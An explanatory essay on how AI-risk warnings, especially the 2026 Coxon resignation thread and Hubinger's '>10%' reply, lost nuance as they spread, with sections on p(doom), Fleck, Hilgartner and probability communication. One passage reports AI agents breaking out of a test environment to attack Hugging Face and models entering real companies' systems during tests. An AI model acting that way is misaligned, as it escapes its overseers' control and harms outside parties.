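# How warnings about AI risk lose nuance between specialists and the public

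## What counts as losing nuance?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence discuss them mostly with one another, in specialist vocabulary. Since 2023 their statements have also reached the general public through news, social media and video, and claims can change on the way. A guess may be reported as a measurement, or a conditional warning may be repeated without its condition. Experts complain about this, and other people complain that experts claim to be misunderstood whenever the public dislikes what it has heard. The following definitions help distinguish the two situations. *Insiders* are people who work on AI risk or follow it closely, and know its vocabulary and background arguments. The *mass audience* meets a statement without that background. *Distortion* is a change in what someone claimed that the original words do not support.

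In September 2026, after a colleague's resignation post drew enormous attention, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, quotes Hubinger's next sentence: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

An insider who reads that fills in a good deal that it leaves unstated. They understand "AI" to mean *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, rather than the chatbot on someone's phone. Hubinger's next sentence supports this reading, since it is about the lack of a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

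Insiders use *p(doom)* to mean someone's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A *subjective probability* is a number for one person's degree of belief, and it need not come from data or a model. Lohn (2026), in the Georgetown University policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and that experts often fall back on their best guesses. Inside a lab, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios explained in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

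Hubinger at least gave a time span, but he did not give conditions. His estimate could be the risk if companies build superintelligence soon with today's techniques, or the risk after allowing for everything that governments and researchers might do first. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* urges people to separate those two numbers. One commenter there objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could drastically overstate the danger.

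### Who the insiders are

Much of this vocabulary comes from online forums. The best known is LessWrong, a site about reasoning well, where AI became so dominant that the team running the site published a post titled *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, p(doom) began as an inside joke in these circles in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about AI's dangers. The community also includes research groups such as METR, which tests AI models and publishes their *time horizon*. This term means the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model completes with a given success rate, though it sounds like a forecast.

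The community also includes many people at the companies that build the technology. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026).

Specialists who use the term "p(doom)" don't always mean the same thing by it. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists what it can refer to: death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), death shortly after superintelligence, and "like 10 other things". A commenter on the post adds an invented conversation. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI systems. Bob puts his at 5%, meaning that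 AI will probably not kill everyone. Bob also thinks it 95% likely that humans lose power, but he finds that an acceptable tradeoff. Neither notices that they agree about what will probably happen and disagree about whether it matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, also complains in the thread on p(doom) that people with the same number "may have wildly different models" behind it.

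*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much speakers leave unsaid. The study used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left implicit about 42% of their value judgements and 40% of their definitions, which are what a newcomer most needs. The exact percentages depend on the models' interpretation, because the method reconstructs missing premises by assuming that the speaker is coherent, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

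### A test for distortion

If insiders can mean different things by the same words, the original wording is a better standard for judging a retelling than what the speaker "really meant". A working test is to compare the original and the retelling on content, certainty, date, conditions and speaker.

A good example is a statement, quoted by Axios, from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and that "most people could die" if that happens. The retellings in the last column are invented.

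| Part | Christiano's statement | A retelling that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Permanent loss of control, then possibly the death of most people | "AI could kill every human being" |
| Certainty | "Expect" for the loss of control, "could" for the deaths | "Most people will die" |
| Date | None | "Humanity has ten years" |
| Conditions | Only if superintelligence comes without more robust alignment | "We are going to lose control of AI" |
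| Speaker | Christiano, giving a personal expectation | "OpenAI admits it expects to lose control" |

Actual retellings can lose nuance in several ways at once. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, describes the departing researcher's warning as one of extinction "from unaligned superintelligence within the next decade". The headline replaces "superintelligence" with "AI", drops the condition "unaligned", and changes "within the next decade" to a specific year. Distortion can also weaken a claim. "Christiano sees some risk in advanced AI" is not alarmist, but it departs from the original about as far as anything in the table.

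A summary can leave things out without distorting the original. "Christiano expects humans to lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves" omits the deaths and the word "permanently", but it keeps the condition, the level of confidence and the speaker. One way to judge a summary is to ask whether the same events would prove both it and the original passage wrong. If they would, the summary is fair. "We are going to lose control of AI" fails this test, because it would be false if superintelligence arrived with excellent alignment and stayed under control, while Christiano's statement would still stand.

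The test doesn't catch every loss of nuance. *Fidelity*, the share of a message's original meaning that survives transmission, can drop even when the wording stays the same. Someone who reposts Hubinger's sentence verbatim passes the test on all five counts, but a reader who takes "AI" to mean today's chatbots and "10%" to be the output of a calculation still comes away with the wrong idea.

### Disagreement is something else

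A listener can also understand a claim and think it false. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is optimistic about the technology, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is not. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of AI. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats, with personal AI assistants blocking hostile persuasion much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would take the most complex software ever written, kept free of bugs for a century or more, and nobody has managed anything like it. Across 9,182 pairings of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, the models classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82%. These disagreements were mainly over forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, rarely over present facts, and more careful quotation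 would not resolve them.

Disagreement can also come from people who are not specialists. Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* criticizes the "deficit model", the assumption that lay people resist expert advice because they lack information and will come round once they have it. Wang gives the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose work government scientists tried to restrict after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The farmers felt that the scientists ignored local variations in fallout and did not understand hill farming. Attributing their resistance to ignorance of radiation would have overlooked knowledge that the scientists lacked.

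The same caution applies to AI. Someone who hears Hubinger's figure, understands that it is a personal guess, and concludes that no company should be allowed to build such a system has understood him correctly. To check whether an objector has understood a claim, one can ask them to restate it. If the restatement passes the five-part test, the dispute is about the claim itself.

### Fleck's circles

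Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, gave an early account of why knowledge changes as it spreads. In a 1935 book on the history of syphilis research, he described "thought collectives", communities whose members exchange ideas and come to see the world alike. A developed collective has a small inner (*esoteric*) circle of specialists and a wide outer (*exoteric*) circle of people who follow the subject without shaping it.

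Specialists who write for the outer circle use everyday language and metaphor, leave out technical detail and skip the points that their colleagues dispute. They also write as authorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, "it seems that" in a scientific paper becomes "it is a fact that" in the popular version. Fleck, as quoted by Wang, called the result "simplified, lucid, and apodictic" (stated as beyond dispute). This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Fleck thought that ideas change a little every time they pass between people, even between two experts, and that they change more when those people think more differently. Even a bacteriologist's report to a family doctor is simpler and more certain than what the bacteriologist knows.

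This suggests that warnings about AI risk will mostly lose information about how certain the specialist is and under what conditions the claim holds, because popular writing drops hedges. It also suggests that the damage will be unusually large. A textbook fact about bacteria is still useful without its qualifications, but "I'd guess more than 10%, and I could be far off" becomes a different claim without them. Fleck adds that lay people tend to overestimate specialists' abilities and underestimate their limits, so they may mistake a senior safety researcher's guess for a finding.

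His account fits social media less well, because he had in mind popular books and articles, in which someone rewrites the inner circle's knowledge for the outer circle. On social media, the outer circle often reads the inner circle's own words. Hubinger's post, for example, caused alarm without a popularizer rewriting it.

Fleck also thought that popular ideas influence specialists. He argued that the old popular notion that syphilis corrupted the blood helped keep researchers searching for a blood test through repeated failures. The circles of specialists and the public also overlap, since an epidemiologist is a lay person on climate change. The history of p(doom) partly illustrates this influence of the public on specialists. The term began as an inside joke and became a public talking point, and by 2026 Lohn was writing a brief to offer policymakers other ways of handling the uncertainty.

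### Hilgartner's objection

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued in *The dominant view of popularization* (1990) against treating the specialists' version of a claim as the true one and every other version as a damaged copy, which is easy to do when discussing lost nuance. He considered three ways of separating real science from popularization and found that none of them works. The first is where a statement appears, but there are many grades of expert and many kinds of forum between the specialist journal and the newspaper. The second is precision, but it comes in degrees, with no natural point at which an account stops being scientific. The third is originality, but scientists restate and summarise a finding many times before it counts as established, sometimes within a single paper.

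Hilgartner then asked who uses the word "distortion", and when. Experts have wide freedom to simplify, which they often use to win support for their own goals, and they keep the right to decide which simplifications are appropriate. Non-experts can therefore be accused of distortion "even if they accurately repeat statements made to them by scientists". Greg Myers, in *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization* (2003), later criticised the same picture for treating the public as a blank slate.

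Writing about AI risk offers examples that support this critique. King advises insiders to keep explicit probabilities for people who understand them and to tell a general audience things like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". This simplification is chosen because it persuades, but if a newspaper had reduced a careful estimate to the same words, some insiders would surely have called it sensational. The public also has its own worries about AI already. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance all rank fairly high among them, and these connect with insiders' own fears about humans losing control. There is also no single expert version to be faithful to, since Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds competing interpretations of AI among both experts and lay people.

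Hilgartner's argument is a strong objection to letting only experts decide what counts as "distortion". It is a weaker one to comparing two statements, since anyone can do that and the result can go against the expert. An insider who gives a reporter a bare percentage has no grounds to object to a headline that repeats it and attributes it to them. The same comparison can be made between an insider's speeches and their technical writing. The objection still applies to questions of degree, because people will disagree about which omissions are serious, and insiders have an interest in the outcome.

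When a warning loses meaning between specialists and the public, three mechanisms can contribute, often together. A *prior* is what a person believes, and how strongly, before hearing a message. *Loss of priors* happens on the listener's side, when a message reaches people who lack the beliefs its first audience used to interpret it. *Audience mismatch* starts with the speaker, who chose what to spell out for one group, while another group with different knowledge and expectations reads the statement. *Reach* is the number of people who meet a message, directly or through retellings. As it grows, so do the chances for someone to pass on an altered version.

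## What happened when one resignation post reached more than 100 million people?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

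In the opening post, Coxon accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The claim that made the news comes in the third post, where he writes that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. This claim is about what other people believe, and Coxon gave no probability of his own.

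In the rest of the thread he mostly addresses colleagues, in their vocabulary. He objects to entering the "endgame" and to trying to "speedrun alignment", meaning to solve it in a hurry while the race is on. He asks researchers whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward) without understanding the mind that comes out of it. He is also more hopeful than the opening suggests. He calls himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thinks that recent accidents have made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. But he doubts that the world is on track to prevent a global race, and thinks that preventing one "may require" a temporary ban on improving AI models. So even before anyone retold the thread, much of its reasoning was in language for people at the labs, although anyone could follow the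 accusation.

### The replies from colleagues

Evan Hubinger gave the 10% estimate in a reply to Coxon's third post, 83 minutes after it appeared, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger began with "Jacob is correct here" and confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, despite lacking a plan for superintelligence.

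The reply doesn't quite confirm what Coxon had written. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, or about 2030, while Hubinger's number covers the ten years to 2036. Colleagues who already knew roughly what both men thought had little reason to care about the difference, but several of the errors in later reports began with it.

Hubinger also wrote on X that the risk from today's models was "low", and that he was "worried" about AI that might soon improve itself. A BBC News report, which Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, includes this remark. The reply to Coxon does not, and many people who saw the 10% figure never saw the remark.

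Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted a longer answer in a personal capacity, with five numbered points. He wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they fear that less responsible rivals will get there first. They can't program how an AI behaves, as they could with ordinary software, and can only nudge it. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also wrote that many staff want to slow down. Of the three Anthropic researchers, Marks gave outsiders the most of the context they lacked.

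Staff at other companies joined in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were on "literal extinction", but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. According to Zeteo's copies, Hubinger's reply, which gave a number, had 40.2 million views by 10 September, about eighty times as many as Wolfe's roughly 506,000. The comparison is loose because Hubinger is more senior and posted three hours earlier.

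### How many people saw it?

Coxon's opening post had more than 115 million views on 9 September, when Axios interviewed him. It had 167 million on 12 September, according to the copy embedded in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026). The technology blogger paddo recorded 169 million the next morning in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The figure was still 169 million on 15 September, when *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the post, so nearly all the growth came in the first four days.

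The post with the extinction claim had 24.1 million views on 10 September, about a fifth of what the opening post had reached a day earlier. Hubinger's reply got more views than the post it answered, and since X displays a quoted post inside the reply, many people probably read Coxon's claim there. But even together, the two posts had only 64 million views. On X at least, the resignation and the phrase "gambling with our lives" were seen much more than the claim about what AI developers believe.

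X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past without reading it, and the same person can add several views. Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, that the posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the views as "over 100 million accounts". The view count supports neither claim. By 13 September the opening post had about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every thousand, though plenty of people read posts without liking or reposting them.

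The number of people who encountered the warning in some form could be higher or lower than the count on X. Coxon gave television interviews, CBS Evening News put Hubinger's words on TikTok, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, as Fortune (2026) reported. Most people reached this way encountered a retelling and never saw the thread.

### What changed in the retelling

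Within days, outlets that seldom discuss alignment were explaining the thread to their audiences. The South African news site Briefly News based *Shut It Down* on the TikTok clip. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World published *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) the day after the resignation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks at length under a short summary. On PBS NewsHour, a Wall Street Journal reporter described the exchange from memory.

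The table shows the five-part test applied to some of these retellings, with examples of each kind of change. These examples can't show how common each kind was.

| Part | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Coxon: AI "could kill us all" | Huamani: AI "could threaten human life" |
| Certainty | Coxon: "could" | Osterhout, in a headline: "The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity" |
| Date | Hubinger: more than 10% "within the next decade" | paddo, in a summary: "over 10% this decade" |
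| Date | Coxon: "by the end of the decade" | Leong, in a headline: "By 2036" |
| Conditions | Hubinger: risk from current models is "low" | BBC News keeps the remark; Axios and Briefly News don't have it |
| Speaker | Hubinger, a serving team leader at Anthropic | Briefly News: "Former Anthropic Employee" |
| Speaker | Coxon, a pretraining researcher | Leong: "Anthropic Safety Researcher" |
| Speaker | Hubinger: "I personally think" | Reporter on TPT: "We think" |

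Some accounts moved the dates in the warnings earlier, and others moved them later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World rendered Coxon's "end of the decade" as "by 2030", which is a reasonable paraphrase, but attaching that date to Hubinger's number is an error. A person who puts the risk at more than 10% by 2036 might put it at 3% by 2030, and Hubinger gave no figure for 2030. The blogger paddo quotes the reply correctly in the body and gets the date wrong only in the summary, which is the part most likely to appear in a link preview. Axios combined three different time spans (Coxon's end of the decade, Hubinger's next decade and Marks's next few years) into one warning about "this decade". Leong gave Coxon's warning Hubinger's longer time span, which makes it less urgent.

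The changes of speaker may matter more. Hubinger's reply was remarkable because he still worked at Anthropic and was criticising its readiness in public. Calling him a former employee makes it seem more like criticism made on the way out. "We think" presents one man's guess as the view of a group, or even of the company. Descriptions of Coxon's credentials also varied. Leong says he spent three years "leading" pretraining efforts, but Coxon claimed only to have done research. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied to the thread that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Osterhout reproduces that reply without noting that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and at OpenAI for much longer.

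The word "could" mostly survived in these examples, although Fleck's account of popular science suggests it would be the first to be dropped. The headlines from Axios, Leong and Zeteo all kept it, and Osterhout's text has "could end humanity" under a headline with "will". The BBC report hedged twice, giving Hubinger's view as a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, that means a more than 10% chance that extinction is possible. Reporters know to keep "could" when they attribute a claim to someone, but they seem to take less care over whose claim it was and which years it covered.

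The remark about current models is harder to judge because it's not clear when Hubinger made it, and some reporters may have published before he did. Axios made the point in its own words, saying that nobody was warning of "an imminent high-level threat". Briefly News included nothing similar, and it quotes a TikTok user who concluded from the clip that "it's already out of control". That person might have thought so anyway, since AI agents had been hacking companies all summer, but someone who heard the 10% figure without the word "low" would be expected to reach the same conclusion.

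Even careful reports lost some nuance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Hubinger accurately and kept Marks's note about personal capacity. But Coxon had written that "many" at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes, and Nolan applied the remark to OpenAI's staff in general. None of the accounts by Nolan, Huamani, Leong or the BBC includes Coxon's optimism about coordination. A short report has to leave something out, and this omission doesn't make any of their sentences false, but their readers wouldn't learn that he thought the problem might be manageable.

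Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" hold this belief, but Huamani's report changed that to "some" of them. The change weakens his claim, though it may well be closer to the truth. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people with views like Coxon's are "a substantial group" at the leading labs but isn't sure they are a majority. Coxon himself had written that many people at OpenAI didn't feel the stakes. A reporter who knows that a source has overgeneralised should probably quote the claim and then correct it openly, because softening it in paraphrase hides both what the source said and the reason to doubt it.

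### Amodei agrees, up to a point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with an essay arguing for a slower pace of AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes its main argument, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. The next day, in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. According to paddo, Amodei also told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

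Readers could easily repeat that last sentence and still interpret it differently, depending on which posts they had seen. Someone who had seen only the opening post could take it as an admission that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while someone who had seen Hubinger's reply could take it as support for the 10%. paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to launch such a gamble, whereas Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Critics said a chief executive would call his product dangerous because it made good marketing.

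### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

People more prominent than Coxon had said similar things before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He announced his departure through The New York Times, so there is no view count to compare. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about one million in the first 48 hours. Lichtenberg, who collected these figures, calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In little more than a day, Coxon's opening post had over 100 times as many views as Sharma's had in two days, and by mid-September it had about 28 times as many as Leike's.

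According to paddo, the replies best explain the post's reach. The company had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time senior current employees publicly confirmed the claim, and one of them gave a number. The BBC's report supports this explanation, since it leads with Hubinger's estimate and mentions Coxon only further down. Some newsrooms evidently considered the confirmation the main story. But the replies can't be the whole explanation. The opening post had at least three times as many views as Hubinger's reply, which quoted a different post, so the resignation was probably spreading well by itself. The replies also don't explain why colleagues spoke up for Coxon when they had not done so for Sharma.

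The episode may have been a *preference cascade*, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it, in which people who have been hiding an opinion start to voice it once enough others do. Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering mechanism, the *availability cascade* that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. The two could easily operate together. The public learns something about what staff believe when an Anthropic researcher writes that colleagues share Coxon's fear, but strangers who repost the thread add no new information, even though they may make the claim feel better supported. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade will amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

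Hostility to data centres is another possible explanation. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. Lichtenberg argues that this gave Coxon an audience already inclined to distrust AI companies. It probably helps to explain the political response, in which the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. It explains the view counts less well. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and a shift from an even split to a majority seems too small to produce a hundredfold difference in views seven months later. People worried about electricity rates also have no particular reason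 to share a post about superintelligence.

The hacking incidents fit the timing better. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. People warning about losing control of AI no longer had to rely on thought experiments, and Coxon and Marks both cited the incidents. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which this year's events had dried out. But the incidents can't have been enough alone, because the AI companies' employees published their open letter in July, after the first reports of the escape, and it drew a much smaller response.

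Planned publicity may also have helped the post spread. Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, and its story went up 18 minutes before the thread. According to paddo, three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, sees "what appears to be a coordinated effort". Lambert calls it "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass campaign, and suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups beforehand to amplify the post. This would explain a fast start, but a handful of policy accounts can't make a post reach more than 100 million people. Exclusive interviews are also common among people who speak out when they leave a company, and Hinton had a major newspaper story too.

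The wording of Coxon's first post probably contributed more to its reach than any of these writers acknowledge. Leike's best-known line was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", a phrase that doesn't identify a culprit. Coxon named two companies and told readers that their own lives were at stake. The post could reach people with no background knowledge because they didn't need any to understand it.

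No one can test how far the post would have spread without any one of these factors. The hacking incidents and the colleagues' replies look like the strongest explanations, because they changed most between February and September. Anger over data centres and the advance publicity probably contributed too. Some of the post's reach may have been luck. Lichtenberg cites research finding that essentially arbitrary events, such as which accounts happen to share a post first, can start a cascade. Lambert doubts that anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would go.

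## Why does "a 10% chance" mean something different to the public?

Most retellings of Hubinger's reply copied the number correctly, even when they changed the date or the speaker. A correct number can still mislead, because "10%" looks the same whether it is based on a count or a hunch.

Some probabilities come from counting. If 2 in every 1,000 houses of a certain type burn down each year, an insurer can put the yearly risk for one of them at 0.2%, and another insurer with the same records will get about the same answer. A subjective probability instead describes how confident a person is. Statisticians often define it through bets. Someone whose subjective probability of rain is 10% thinks $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Someone else may think the ticket is worth $30, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake as long as each person's own probabilities are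 consistent.

Subjective probabilities can still be informative. A person who makes hundreds of forecasts builds up a record, and anyone can check whether the events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Some forecasters do well on this test without a formal model. But nobody can build up a record on human extinction, and a bet on it wouldn't work either, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

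Insiders give numbers partly because "might" can mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. In the LessWrong post *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) writes that when insiders say there is a "20% chance" of extinction, they mean roughly "it seems unlikely but far from impossible".

### What people assume about an expert's number

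Valentine argues that "a 10% chance" conveys more to the public than the speaker's own uncertainty. A machine learning researcher at an AI company sounds like an expert, and when experts state probabilities in their own field, they have usually used some well-understood procedure. Rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls all work this way. If a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to having guessed, you would probably be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number. So it's not enough for insiders to reply that a probability only ever reports the speaker's own uncertainty, because the context led the listener to expect a number based on such a procedure, whatever the speaker meant.

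Jake Gold, a software engineer, makes a similar argument with less sympathy in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold points out that epidemiologists in the COVID debates had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare, while people who forecast AI extinction have nothing comparable. Gold adds that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019. This is a weaker point, since more years in the field don't supply the missing data, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on AI for decades, gives similar numbers.

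Even rain forecasts, which Valentine treats as the familiar case, confuse many people. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase means, using open and multiple-choice questions. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about three in ten days with conditions like these. Only in New York did a majority choose this reading. In all four European cities, people rated it the least appropriate of the three options. They rated rain in 30% of the area higher, and the most popular answer was rain for 30% of the time, which treats rain as certain.

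The same paper describes a psychiatrist who told patients that a drug carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have them, but many patients expected trouble in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend saying what the percentage is a percentage of. A psychiatrist can do that by talking about ten patients, but Hubinger couldn't have, because there is no group of planets that built superintelligence and where everyone died on one in ten.

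Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. The answers were consistently too close to 50%, and they varied with the readers' politics and views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same bias towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. If AI warnings work similarly, a specialist who replaces "2%" with "very unlikely" may lead the public to infer a higher probability.

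### How far should a listener move?

Mistakes about where a number came from matter because they affect how much people change their minds. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 1% chance of AI killing everyone, and then hears an expert say 10%. A simple rule for combining the two is a weighted average:

new belief = weight × reported number + (1 − weight) × old belief

Suppose a listener who puts the risk at 1% hears an expert say 10%. If the listener believes the expert's team calculated the number with a well-tested model, a weight of 90% might be reasonable, which gives a new estimate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%. If the listener knows the number is one informed person's guess, a weight of 20% might be more suitable, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. The expert said the same thing in both cases, so the 6.3-point difference comes entirely from what the listener believed about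 the method.

An insider who already believes the chance is 10% stays at 10%, however much weight they give the statement, but the same statement can multiply a stranger's estimate by nine. This is the simplest form of loss of priors. It also helps to explain how Hubinger could write his reply with what Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, calls a "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

| Belief before hearing "10%" | Belief after, at 90% weight | Belief after, at 20% weight |
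|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% | 42% |

Some audiences do start where the last row does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event at Harvard gave, before it began, an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. They had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical, and the question asked about "unimpeded" AI development. Still, Hubinger's estimate should have reassured them. The wider public may not start at 1% either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll, taken after the September warnings, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. "Moderate" can't be converted into a percentage, but it probably isn't 1% for most of them.

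Averaging is a simplification. Under Bayes' rule, a stricter method, the size of the update depends on how much more likely the expert would be to say "10%" if the danger were real than if it weren't. The difference matters when several experts speak. Averaging in three reports of 10%, each at 20% weight, would move the first listener from 1% to 2.8%, then 4.2%, then 5.4%. If all three experts got their numbers from the same arguments, the later reports contain little new evidence, and the listener has moved too far. Colleagues know which experts have been reading each other, but a stranger watching the replies to Coxon accumulate had no easy way to tell.

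### The numbers people give

Experts' p(doom) figures range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because the term covers different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several of them. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), unusually, record the time span and conditions that came with each figure. The table also includes Scott Alexander's collection from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

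| Who | Figure | For what | When, or on what condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not given | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
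| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Alexander |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | His own post |
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | No number | "Doom" | Less likely than a nuclear holocaust | Axios |

The figures in the second column don't reliably rank people by pessimism. Williams may be no more pessimistic overall than Irving. If Williams saw a 50% chance of regulation and thought it would remove the danger completely, the overall estimate would be 35% rather than 70%. A person's number also isn't fixed. Hinton gave "between 10% and 50%" in 2023, according to Alexander, while Axios gives 10% to 20%.

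### Is a guess worth stating?

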